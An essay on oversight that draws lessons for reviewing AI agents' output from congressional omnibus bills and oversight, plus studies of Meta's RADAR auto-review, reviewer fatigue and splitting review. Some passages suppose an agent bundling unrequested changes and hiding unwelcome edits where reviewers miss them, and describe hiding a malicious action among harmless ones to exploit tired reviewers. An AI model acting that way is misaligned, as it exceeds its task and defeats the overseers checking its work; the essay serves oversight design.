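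Curry argues that House leaders do this deliberately. He interviewed 30 members of Congress and staffers and analyzed 275 important House bills from 2001 to 2008. Bills on the Speaker's priority subjects reached the floor an average of 127 hours after leaving committee, compared with 228 hours for other bills. The priority bills were also about 50% longer. In an extreme case from 2008, the House began considering a dense 100-page energy tax bill two minutes after it left committee.

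Leaders can also change a bill after the committee has finished with it by writing changes into the resolution that sets the terms of debate. The changes take effect when the House adopts the resolution. About 6% of these resolutions contained such changes in 1989–90, compared with 33% in 2007–08.

Party leaders willingly summarize bills for members who haven't had time to read them. A staffer in a party leadership office told Curry that members won't read a 1,500-page bill, adding, "You can certainly cherry pick what you give to them." Members know that these summaries are slanted, but often have no other source of information before the vote.

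The interviews make Curry's explanation of the timing figures more convincing, although leaders could also be hurrying the bills they care about to meet a deadline. One leadership staffer said that deadlines are sometimes the reason, but that at other times leaders want to keep people from looking too closely. Some members, however, said they had enough time, and one explained that colleagues on the committee were specialized enough to know whom to ask.

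### Checking that members don't see

A member of Congress who hasn't read a bill may still be voting on something specialists have checked. In *Just How Unorthodox*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) argue that other scholars have missed much of this work because it happens in private. In 2019 they interviewed ten people with inside knowledge of omnibus spending bills, most of them current or former congressional staff.

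The interviewees described party leaders mainly as coordinators. A former Senate leadership aide said that committee clerks do 90% of the work on the spending bills that form the core of a package. The clerks pass on what they cannot settle, a process known as *escalation*. The aide estimated that perhaps 5% goes to the committees' staff directors and 2% reaches the party leaders. These are one person's rough figures, and they don't cover the unrelated measures that leaders add to the package.

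But the interviewees said that an unrelated measure rarely gets in unless the committee responsible for its subject approves. For a bill about public land, committee staff might check the map and consult the agency that drew it. They have reason to be careful, because approving a measure that later causes trouble would embarrass their chair. The senior Democrat and senior Republican on the relevant committee in each chamber must all agree, which gives the minority party a veto.

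Reynolds and Hanson also used plagiarism-detection software to compare the omnibus spending laws of 2007 to 2016 with other bills. They identified 235 added measures that were not spending bills. Members had already introduced 94% of these as separate bills, but the added measures had generally gone through fewer hearings and markups than important laws of the same period. Their sponsorship was also slightly less bipartisan, averaging 0.32 on a scale from 0 (all sponsors from one party) to 1 (evenly split), compared with 0.38 for all laws.

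An earlier bill with the same wording proves that the text already existed, but not that anyone checked it. The evidence that committees checked it comes from ten insiders, some of whom were describing their own work.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024), Congress enacted 147 of the 149 regular spending bills for fiscal years 2012 to 2024 as parts of packages. The House Appropriations Committee had already approved 95% of those 147 bills, and its Senate counterpart had approved 70%. The full House had passed 49% of them separately, and the full Senate only 11%. Specialists had therefore usually worked on the individual bills, even though most senators had never voted on them separately.

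Krutz concludes that omnibus bills are, up to a point, good for Congress. They let it act when a subject is split among many committees or when the president would veto a measure sent alone. He also thinks the practice limits itself, because leaders who overuse it risk losing their positions or provoking a veto. He admits that members deliberate less and that voters find it harder to tell what their representatives supported. But he gives a lot of weight to how much Congress gets done, and by that standard a bad measure that passes unnoticed counts as a success. His conclusion is therefore less reassuring for an overseer who needs every part of a package to be sound.

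### The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and at least one member did not know she had voted for this.

The ban was a short section of a budget bill that dealt mainly with taxes, health care and other spending. House Republicans released the text late on Sunday, May 11, and the news site 404 Media reported the ban the next morning in *Republicans Try to Cram Ban on AI Regulation Into Budget Reconciliation Bill*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it that week on a party-line vote. By Friday, May 16, Branch and Beller (2025) of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, had published its section number and a list of state laws at risk in *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*. Fortune (2025) reported the same day that state governments were outraged.

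The House passed the bill on May 22, again along party lines and, according to the news aggregator Particle, by a single vote. Waldman (2025), in *The Budget Bill's Troubling AI Provision*, gives two reasons for putting such a clause in a budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill with 51 votes, while opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold on other bills. Budget bills are also so large that party members vote with their party.

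On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on social media that she had not known about the section, on pages 278 and 279. According to the Washington Examiner, she added that she would have voted against the bill if she had known. The bill would have failed if she had voted no and no other votes had changed. Two days later, at a hearing that MeriTalk covered, Greene said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, which were indeed the core of the bill.

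Greene defended herself by saying that members get the full text very close to the vote, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill*. But the ban had been in the news for ten days by then. Raw Story reported that Democrats criticized her for ignoring their warnings about the bill. She may have discounted those warnings because they came from the other party. The Republican colleagues she was more likely to believe had little reason to point out a clause that might lose them votes. According to PolitiFact, other representatives who had voted for the bill also criticized the AI section afterwards.

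Senators then rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband funding. On July 1 they voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) explains that a handful of Republicans had come out against it, which was enough to defeat it because the Democrats were united. The count probably exaggerates senators' opposition to the ban, since its remaining supporters had little to gain from defending it once it was sure to lose. Still, the clause had passed the House as part of a package and failed when the Senate voted on it separately.

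### Reading periods, single subjects and separate votes

The House already has a rule that gives members more time with a bill, which is the obvious response to Greene's complaint, but Curry found that the House almost always waives it. The rule says a bill must wait three days after leaving committee. These are calendar days, so if a committee finishes at 1 a.m. and the House meets again at 6 a.m., one of them is already over. Committees' own rules can be just as weak. One staffer told Curry about a committee that had to release drafts 48 hours before a markup but released one only 15 hours before, after the deadline for amendments had passed.

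The House so rarely enforces its waiting period that there is little evidence on what enforcing it would achieve. Enforcement would probably not make most members competent reviewers. In *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, Curry argues that most members lack the technical knowledge to see what a bill would do, even if they read it, and he recommends more expert staff.

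Extra time may be more useful to people outside Congress. Journalists found the AI clause within hours, and state governments objected within days. House leaders seem to take outside readers seriously, since in Curry's data the quarter of bills with the most potential for lobbying reached the floor after an average of 102 hours, compared with about 255 hours for the rest. But Greene's case shows that outsiders can find a clause in time and still fail to reach the person voting.

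A single-subject rule would have kept the AI ban out of a budget bill. Many US states have such a rule in their constitutions. Congress has no general equivalent, but the Senate's Byrd rule similarly requires every part of this kind of budget bill to focus mainly on the budget. In May, Senator John Cornyn doubted that the AI ban would pass this test. The Daily Signal's *'Big, Beautiful Bill' Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement* reports that the version tied to broadband money passed it. This is only one case, but it suggests that drafters can get around a subject rule by linking a measure to a permitted subject.

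The effect of a single-subject rule also depends on what counts as a subject. In the scheme Krutz used, a bill on Medicare, childhood vaccination and medical research covers one broad area or three narrow ones. A strict rule would also stop some useful packages. Committee staff told Reynolds and Hanson that they had started bundling small public lands bills because a few senators were blocking the bills one by one. One of these bills was for Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title because of a nineteenth-century surveying error.

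Separate votes have the most direct evidence in their favor, which comes from the AI ban. But someone had to single out that clause first, and voting on every section of a thousand-page bill would again leave members with too much to read. Separate votes can also undo a compromise. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees described packages in which each of the four senior committee members gets something that the others may oppose. If Congress voted on these items one at a time, some would fail, and their sponsors would have no reason to support the rest.

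People who have the power to reject parts of a package may hold back from using it because they need to keep bargaining. For about a year from January 1997, the president could cancel individual budget items in a bill after Congress had passed it. Krutz notes that Bill Clinton used this power selectively, and suggests that a president who cut most of a bill one year could expect little from Congress the next.

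### One approval for a large AI-written change

An overseer of an AI system could easily face a similar choice, though none of this research was about AI. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. The agent submits a 6,000-line change that fixes the fault but also replaces several software libraries, reorganizes the customer database and lets more employees see payment records. The overseer wants the fix today, and rejecting the change means going without it. If the agent also wrote the description, the overseer is relying on the author's summary, much as members of Congress rely on summaries from their leaders. A plan can cause the same problem. Someone who approves a forty-step research plan because of its goal may not notice that step 31 gives the agent access to patient records.

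The comparison is weaker on motive. Leaders often attach a measure because they expect opposition to it. An agent may have made the extra edits because they seemed useful, and those edits may be no worse than the fix. An agent trained to win approval might learn to put unwelcome edits where reviewers tend to miss them, but we can't learn from research on Congress whether that happens.

A company also has fewer people checking its work than a legislature does. Journalists, state governments, an opposition party and a second chamber all scrutinized the AI ban within seven weeks. An internal code change may get no such scrutiny, so a waiting period would probably help less there unless the company assigned someone to review the change during that time.

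Splitting the work is often easier for a company than for Congress. The main argument for keeping a package whole is that it protects a political deal, and here there is no deal to protect. The agent will still fix the billing fault if the overseer turns down the new database. The overseer can ask for the fix alone and have the agent submit the other edits as separate changes. Some edits may depend on one another, and somebody still has to check that the parts work together.

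If the overseer can't split the change, it can partly make up for this by borrowing the way committees clear measures added to a bill. For each part, the overseer can ask which specialist reviewer approved it, what that reviewer checked, and whether anyone has edited it since. In Congress, much of this clearing happens in private, so an ordinary member may not know whether a committee studied a clause or let it through as a favor. A company, by contrast, can attach the answers to the change.

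## Which outputs should be read, sampled or let through?

If reviewers can properly check only 80 of a day's 400 code changes, their overseer has to choose which 80. *Triage* means deciding which outputs people read in full, which they sample and which they let through.

Congress has a similar problem, because the government agencies that carry out its laws make far more decisions than its members could follow. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of watching them. In *police-patrol* oversight, members inspect what agencies do without waiting for a complaint, while in *fire-alarm* oversight they investigate only after someone complains.

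McCubbins argues in a later article, *Abdication or Delegation?*, that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. With alarms, they spend no time on agencies that are behaving well. A complaint also shows that voters care about the problem, so a member who fixes it can claim credit, whereas a patrol may find problems that no voter minds. Federal law makes alarms easier to raise by requiring agencies to announce planned rules, take comments and publish a record of their reasons. But Congress may not rely on alarms as heavily as this suggests. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, reports exploratory evidence that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

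None of this work is about AI, but an overseer of AI agents has the same two options. The overseer can have reviewers inspect some of the output, or let the output through and wait for someone to report a problem.

### When a complaint is informative

People who complain may be wrong or have their own reasons for complaining. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislature that must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing whether it improves on the current policy. An outsider who knows tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse, but may lie. A third party may then reveal the truth, in which case an outsider who lied is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation before it decides.

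Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help the legislature learn without investigating:

- Liars face a penalty.
- Someone may verify the report.
- The outsider probably wants the same result as the legislature.
- Somebody has taken a costly action that the legislature can see. For example, an agency would not go through an expensive process to propose a trivial change, so the proposal itself shows that the change is fairly large.

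With few exceptions, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm.

The penalty lets the legislature rule out only lies that would gain an outsider less than the expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 units and the chance of verification is 20%, so the expected penalty is 2. An outsider who would gain 1 from lying tells the truth, but one who would gain 5 lies anyway.

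A customer who reports that an AI-written program crashes meets these conditions fairly well. The customer wants a working program, as the overseer does, and an engineer can often reproduce the crash in minutes. A consultant who says that a rival's AI-written market report is misleading is harder to believe, and checking the claim could take as long as reviewing the report would have.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, warn that biased people raise biased alarms. In one of their examples, students complain to the professor about an unexpectedly low grade from a teaching assistant, but not about an unexpectedly high one. They also discuss a model of appeals courts in which a judge dissents to alert the Supreme Court to a bad decision. A judge whose views are too extreme dissents too often, and the Supreme Court may start to ignore the warnings. In their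 own analysis, which concerns elections, they find that voters can learn a lot about the incumbent from a challenger's accusations, provided that voters can verify them with almost no effort.

### Harms that nobody reports

Many people could report problems in AI output. A customer may notice a double charge, an engineer may find that a colleague's agent has broken a program, and a scientist may fail to reproduce a result in an AI-written paper. Monitoring software can also report crashes.

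Other faults would probably go unreported. A customer whom the billing program charges too little has no reason to complain. Someone whose job application an AI system wrongly rejects may never find out why. A thief who discovers a security hole will keep quiet about it, and readers may not question a flawed report that confirms what they already believed. Small losses spread over many people are also easy to miss. McCubbins points out that Congress risks little politically when scattered groups fail to speak up, because they are unlikely to influence elections. But an overseer that cares about the harm itself can't ignore these losses just because nobody complains.

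Relying on complaints can also change how people work. *Drive and Wave* studies the Los Angeles police, who became more accountable to the public from 1998 and less so from late 2002. The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% when accountability rose, and recovered when accountability fell. For drug and prostitution offenses, the drop was almost 50%. The county sheriff's department showed no such pattern, even at stations surrounded by areas the city police patrolled, so a general change in crime is an unlikely explanation.

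One plausible reading is that people complain about arrests they think are wrong, but not about drug dealers the police fail to arrest. If so, AI review could have the same problem. Developers waiting for approval will object when a reviewer blocks a good change, but they have little reason to object when a reviewer lets a bad one through. A manager who judges reviewers by the complaints against them would therefore encourage them to approve.

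Alarms also tend to come after the damage. That may be acceptable when a team can undo the fault by reverting a code change, but not when an agent publishes patients' records.

### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample is a form of police patrol, and it can find faults that nobody would report. Suppose agents produce 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and reviewers read 100 items chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all 10 bad items is

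(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

so the reviewers have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. If only one item is bad, their chance of seeing it is 10%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 260 items in the first case and 950 in the second.

These figures assume that reviewers recognize every bad item they read. If they notice only 60% of them, the 65% chance falls to about 46%.

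On average, the sample of 100 contains just one of the 10 bad items, and the other nine go through. Finding it is still useful, because an agent that made a mistake once may have repeated it, and reviewers can search for similar cases.

Sampling is better for measuring common faults than for ruling out rare ones. If 200 of the 1,000 items contained a false citation, a random sample of 100 would include between 13 and 27 of them about 95% of the time. That is enough to show that the agent has a serious problem with citations. But a clean sample is weak evidence that there are no rare faults. If 28 of the 1,000 items were bad, about one sample in 20 would contain none of them. An overseer worried about a single change that deletes the company's backups should not rely on a 10% sample.

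### Flagging the riskiest changes

Reviewers can do better than picking items at random if something helps them guess which ones are bad. At Meta, a machine-learning model gives every code change a risk score, based mainly on how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in software already in use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the purpose of the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

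Applied to 1,000 changes of which 10 would cause an incident, that works out as follows:

| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

A reviewer who reads the 100 flagged changes sees six of the 10 bad ones. A random 100 would include one on average. But 94 of the flagged changes are harmless, and the four bad ones that weren't flagged go through unless another check stops them.

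An overseer that reads only the flagged changes can't tell how many bad ones the score misses, except from incidents that people notice later. It could also read a random 50 of the other 900. In a single batch, that sample would have only about a 20% chance of including at least one of the four bad changes. Over twenty batches, the 1,000 extra readings would turn up four or five bad changes, enough for a rough estimate of what the score misses.

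### How RADAR decides what humans need not read

Meta uses the risk score in a system called RADAR, which approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that the company wanted it because the number of code changes per developer had risen by 51% in one year and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. The company attributes more than 80% of the increase in changes to AI agents.

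Suppose an agent submits a change that deletes unused code, following a *runbook*, a prewritten prompt for one type of task. RADAR first checks whether changes from this runbook are eligible. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have produced enough changes to judge by, none of which caused an incident and few of which humans reverted or rejected. Meta can also block a runbook permanently if it has caused an incident or works on sensitive code.

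RADAR then applies fixed rules, which exclude, for example, open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law. If the change passes, RADAR compares its risk score with a cut-off. A language model then reads the edits and looks for safe features, such as the removal of unused code, and warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. The change passes this step only if the model finds no warning signs and has a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. How much this step adds depends on how good the model is at reviewing code.

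Automated tests provide a further check, and changes that fail any check go to a human reviewer. Each runbook also has a daily cap, between 10 and 2,000 changes, so that a faulty runbook cannot flood the shared code. An approved change waits for a set period, during which a human can still reject it, and then *lands*, Meta's term for entering the shared code.

The requirements depend on where the change came from:

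| Source of the change | What Meta checks about the source | Usual risk cut-off | Does AI read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic edit with fully specified steps | The editing program, once | None | No |
| Bulk edit written by AI | The program's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Agent following a runbook | The runbook's 60-day record | Safest 50% if Meta has put it on a trusted list, otherwise 20% | Yes |
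| Human | The author's role and responsibilities | Safest 5% | Yes |

By default, a human's change needs a much safer score than a change from a trusted runbook. A runbook produces many similar changes, so its record may be a good guide to the next one, whereas a human's next change could be almost anything. If a human's change passes, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it later. Changes that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

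Parts of the company can set their own cut-offs. One part effectively ignores the risk score for changes from automated sources and relies on the AI reviewer.

### RADAR's safety record

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues reported on it. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

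RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the rest to humans, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code as well as humans do. In the worked example above, the flagged changes cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the others before anyone has reviewed either group. RADAR is usually more selective than that, since even a trusted runbook's changes normally have to score in the safest half. The changes it selects would probably have a good record even if its AI reviewer added nothing.

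The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of those may never have entered the shared code, in which case they could not have caused an incident. But this can't explain most of the difference in incidents. Counting only the changes that RADAR landed would raise its relative incident rate from a fiftieth to about a thirtieth at most, although it could raise its relative revert rate from a third to about a half.

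A fairer test would randomly assign changes that RADAR considers safe to either RADAR or a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups could affect the results. They also point out that developers fix some faults without recording an incident, and revert some changes only as a precaution. In a footnote, they report that experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence that skipping human review did little harm, but they do not report how many incidents there were.

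Meta also relaxed a risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable, but readers can't check this because they give only overall ratios for reverts and incidents, not separate figures from before and after the cut-off was relaxed.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". That figure is unusable as stated, because no duration can fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that changes with human review took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The paper also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, which is possible.

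### When more cases make a reviewer worse

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that having a human review everything that could be dangerous can make a system less safe, because each case uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless requests may *rubber-stamp* the next one, approving it without really checking it.

Turan tests the idea in a simulation. An AI agent proposes 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, and a language model scores many of them for risk. Actions below a chosen score go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

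reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has handled and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases. Reliability is down to 60% by the 45th case and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. If all 125 actions go to this reviewer, about half of them arrive when reliability is at its minimum.

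A dangerous action can get through because its risk score is too low to trigger review or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Sending the reviewer more cases reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
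|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a second simulation, a system that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sends 26% of routine actions stops it every time until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, but becomes just as vulnerable as that number approaches 250.

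No humans took part. The results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan says a study of real reviewers is still needed. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so a lunch break or a second reviewer could change the best share considerably. Turan also deliberately chose difficult actions and decided which counted as dangerous. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same actions.

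The percentages therefore don't show how many cases a real reviewer should get. But if reviewers do tire, sending them a harmless case means they will give later cases less attention, even if they correctly approve the harmless one. This is consistent with what happened at the company described earlier, where human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment as output grew, although they may just have been short of time.

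### How much work to delegate

An overseer can also reduce the load on reviewers by giving agents less of the work that needs checking. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a rule for dividing delegated work among types of task. If an agent gets a proportion *p* of its outputs right before review, the amount of that task to delegate under review is proportional to

*p* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

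The rule comes from minimizing the total cost of oversight while requiring a certain amount of correct work. The first *p* is there because an agent that is right more often produces more correct work. The square root comes from Azevedo's assumption that oversight costs more when *p* is close to 0 or 1. Azevedo reasons that most of a very weak agent's outputs need redoing, and that reviewing a very strong agent's outputs rarely turns up an error.

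The formula peaks at *p* = 0.75. Unless a separate limit applies, an agent that is right half the time gets 77% as much work as one at the peak, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 64% as much. The rule does not mean that reviewers should read 75% of the output, or that they should read most closely where the agent is 75% accurate. It also doesn't account for how much harm an error would do, so a spelling correction and a change to payment encryption would get the same allocation if the agent were equally accurate at both.

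Azevedo's formula for the minimum amount of review is probably more useful. Suppose an agent gets 55% of its outputs right and the overseer needs 80% to be right after review. If reviewers correct 65% of the wrong outputs they read, each output they read has a 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.2925 chance of going from wrong to right. To raise accuracy by 25 percentage points, they must read at least 0.25/0.2925, or about 85%, of the outputs.

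If the same reviewers read 20% of the outputs, as in the example of 80 changes out of 400, they would raise the share of correct outputs only from 55% to about 61%. To reach 80%, the agent would have to be right about 77% of the time before review. These figures assume that the outputs they read contain errors at the average rate, so using a good risk score to choose them would improve the result. Even if they read every output, these reviewers could not raise the share from 55% to 90%.

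To use the formula, an overseer has to know how often the agent is right before review. Good reviewers can hide this, which Azevedo warns about and calls *masking*. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. An overseer that looks only at the finished work may conclude that the agent needs less supervision. Recording the errors that reviewers find in a random sample, before anyone corrects them, would give a better estimate.

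Azevedo tested the theory mainly on synthetic data, using a simulator built on the same assumptions. In 28 simulated conditions, the predicted quality was always within 0.002 of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the calculations are consistent, but not that real agents and reviewers behave as the theory assumes. In another experiment, sending work to the right reviewer and prioritizing uncertain items raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579. Azevedo did not compare the theory with strong alternatives, such as established methods for choosing which software to test.

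The simulated reviewers catch a fixed share of errors however many outputs they have read, so the model leaves out the fatigue that explains Turan's results. The simulated agents also don't adapt to the reviewers. A predictable rule for choosing what to review generally protects less well against a system that adapts to it.

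## How can one large output be split among specialist reviewers?

A change that triage marks for full reading can still be too large for one person to review. Suppose an agent writes a 10,000-line change that lets an online shop's customers pay in four monthly installments. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 20 hours, or five days at four hours a day. It would also be hard to find one reviewer who knows enough about card payments, tax and databases to judge all of it.

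The simplest way to split the work is to give each reviewer one part of the output. One reviewer takes the checkout page, another the program that charges cards, another the refund program and another the accounting records, at about 2,500 lines each. They finish in five hours. But suppose a customer pays two $50 installments on a $200 purchase and then returns it. The refund program pays back the full price, as it did when customers paid everything at once, so the customer receives $200 after paying $100. The four reviewers would probably miss this error, because the charging program correctly collects $50 a month and refunding the full price looks right to someone who hasn't seen how the customer paid.

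Congress divides its work by subject. If the company did the same, specialists in card payments, tax and databases would each read the lines that concern their subject, wherever they appear. Somebody would first have to sort the lines, as the parliamentarians do with bills, and some lines won't fit any subject. For example, the company has no specialist in calendars, so a time zone error in the code that calculates due dates could go unnoticed, and some customers would be charged late fees although they paid on time. Other lines concern two subjects, and each specialist may assume that the other has checked them.

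Dividing by type of fault gives every reviewer the whole change but only one thing to look for, such as security holes, breaches of consumer credit law or code that is expensive to run. These reviewers can spot a fault that stretches across several parts if it is their type. But three of them have to read 30,000 lines in total, though each may read faster than someone looking for everything. They may also all overlook an early-repayment button that does nothing, because it isn't insecure, illegal or expensive to run.

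The overseer can also divide the work by level of detail. One reviewer reads the five-page design, another checks how the programs exchange data, and another reads the code line by line. Suppose the design allows one late fee per missed installment, but the code charges a new fee every time it retries a declined card. The design is sensible and the code runs without errors, so only someone who compares the two will see the problem. One person also has to read all 10,000 lines of code, unless the overseer splits that job by part.

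These faults are invented, and a good reviewer would sometimes look beyond the assignment. But each method leaves some faults that no reviewer is assigned to find. Combining methods helps and need not triple the reading. If four reviewers divide the change by part and a security specialist also reads the 1,500 lines that handle card numbers, they read 11,500 lines in total.

### Different halves or the same half

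Suppose there are only two reviewers. Each has time to read 5,000 lines, half of the output, and catches 80% of the faults in what they read. If they read different halves, they catch 80% of all the faults. If they read the same half, a fault there has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of getting past both, so they catch 96% of the faults in that half and none in the other, or 48% of the total. This assumes that faults are evenly spread and that the reviewers' misses are independent.

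The first reader of a line finds 80% of its faults, and a second reader finds 80% of the remaining 20%, or another 16%. Reading one part of the output a second time is therefore worth more than reading another part for the first time only if faults in the part read twice were originally more than five times as common, or are more than five times as harmful. This may be true of the code that stores card numbers, but probably not of the layout of the checkout page.

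The refund fault is different because a reviewer has to read both programs to see it. If a fifth of all faults are like this, two reviewers with separate halves catch 80% of the other four-fifths, or 64% of the total. Reading the same half is still worse, at 38%. However carefully they read, reviewers who stay within their own halves can't catch more than 80% of all faults.

### Whose approval should count

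When two reviewers judge the same change, the overseer needs a rule for combining their answers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compare organizations by how they combine the judgments of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, in which a minimum number of members must approve.

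Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of bad changes and rejects 10% of good ones. If the reviewers err independently, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Bad changes passed | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two can approve | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes are bad. Compared with using one reviewer, requiring both reviewers to approve stops 16 more bad changes but rejects 81 more good ones. That is worthwhile if passing a bad change does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Letting either reviewer approve does the reverse, passing 16 more bad changes and rejecting 81 fewer good ones. So, ignoring reviewers' time, one of these two rules is always at least as good as a single reviewer.

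The rules differ a lot in how much of the reviewers' time they use. If both reviewers must approve a change, the second has to read the 830 changes that the first passed, but if either can approve it, the second reads only the 170 that the first rejected. Requiring approval from two out of three reviewers leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on one reviewer, but at least two people have to read every change.

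Two reviewers are independent if one's mistake on a change doesn't make the other's more likely. If both miss the same 20% of bad changes, requiring two approvals still lets that 20% through. Two copies of one AI model might miss nearly the same changes.

Requiring two approvals also helps much less when the reviewers look for different things. Suppose a change's only fault is a security hole. The security reviewer approves it 20% of the time. The legal reviewer approves it 90% of the time, as with any legally sound change. Both approve it 18% of the time, which is hardly better than the security reviewer alone. If each reviewer rejects 10% of good changes, requiring both approvals rejects 19% of them, and requiring five rejects 41%. An overseer with many specialists could let each one block a change only for a fault in that specialist's own field, and ask for the reason so that the overseer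 can overrule a weak objection.

### Sending the hard cases up

Specialists are scarce, so it matters which cases reach them. In a model published by the economist Luis Garicano in 2000, workers learn to solve common problems and pass on the rest. The people above them know how to solve rarer problems and can pass the hardest ones further up. Each layer is smaller than the one below because fewer problems reach it. Congressional staff working on omnibus spending bills escalate disagreements in roughly this way.

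The encryption expert in the first example had time for 16 changes a day. If first-line reviewers settle 90% of changes themselves and escalate the rest, the expert can support 160 changes a day. If they settle 95%, the expert can support 320. Training first-line reviewers to settle that extra 5% can therefore add as much capacity as hiring a second expert.

In Garicano's model, workers learn less and ask more when communication gets easier, and they settle more problems themselves when learning gets easier. AI tools could plausibly have either effect on review, though the model was not about AI. A tool that explains unfamiliar code would help first-line reviewers settle more cases, while a tool that prepares a case for the expert would make it easier to escalate.

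Workers in the model know when they can't solve a problem, but a reviewer who misses a security hole thinks the change is fine and approves it. If 40 of 400 changes need the expert and first-line reviewers recognize 70% of them, the other 12 never reach the expert. A better expert would not help with those 12, but the expert could find some of them by reading a random sample of approved changes.

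People may also fail to escalate because they are reluctant to challenge someone senior. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for organizing chains of human and AI workers, cites research on this problem in aviation and medicine. It suggests that an AI agent could behave similarly, because training can make it too ready to agree and follow instructions.

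### Breaking a task into pieces that people can judge

AI researchers began studying how to divide up checking because they often train a model on human judgments of its output, and people can't judge output that takes too long to read or requires knowledge they lack. The search for ways around this is called *scalable oversight*.

The research nonprofit Ought explored *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small questions. Different people answer these, each seeing little of the whole, and others combine the answers. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related idea, *recursive reward modeling*, in 2018. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model. In the recursive version, models trained this way on easier tasks help people judge the output of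 models on harder ones. For the installment change, one AI assistant might describe what each program does and another might look for contradictions between the programs, and a person would use both to judge the whole change.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this approach on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the books they trained on averaged more than 100,000. A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each section. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and continued until there was one summary of the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten.

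People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two of its own. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which might itself be a set of summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the whole book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, ratings that human summaries also sometimes received. But its average rating was far below that of the human summaries, and its summaries often read like lists of events.

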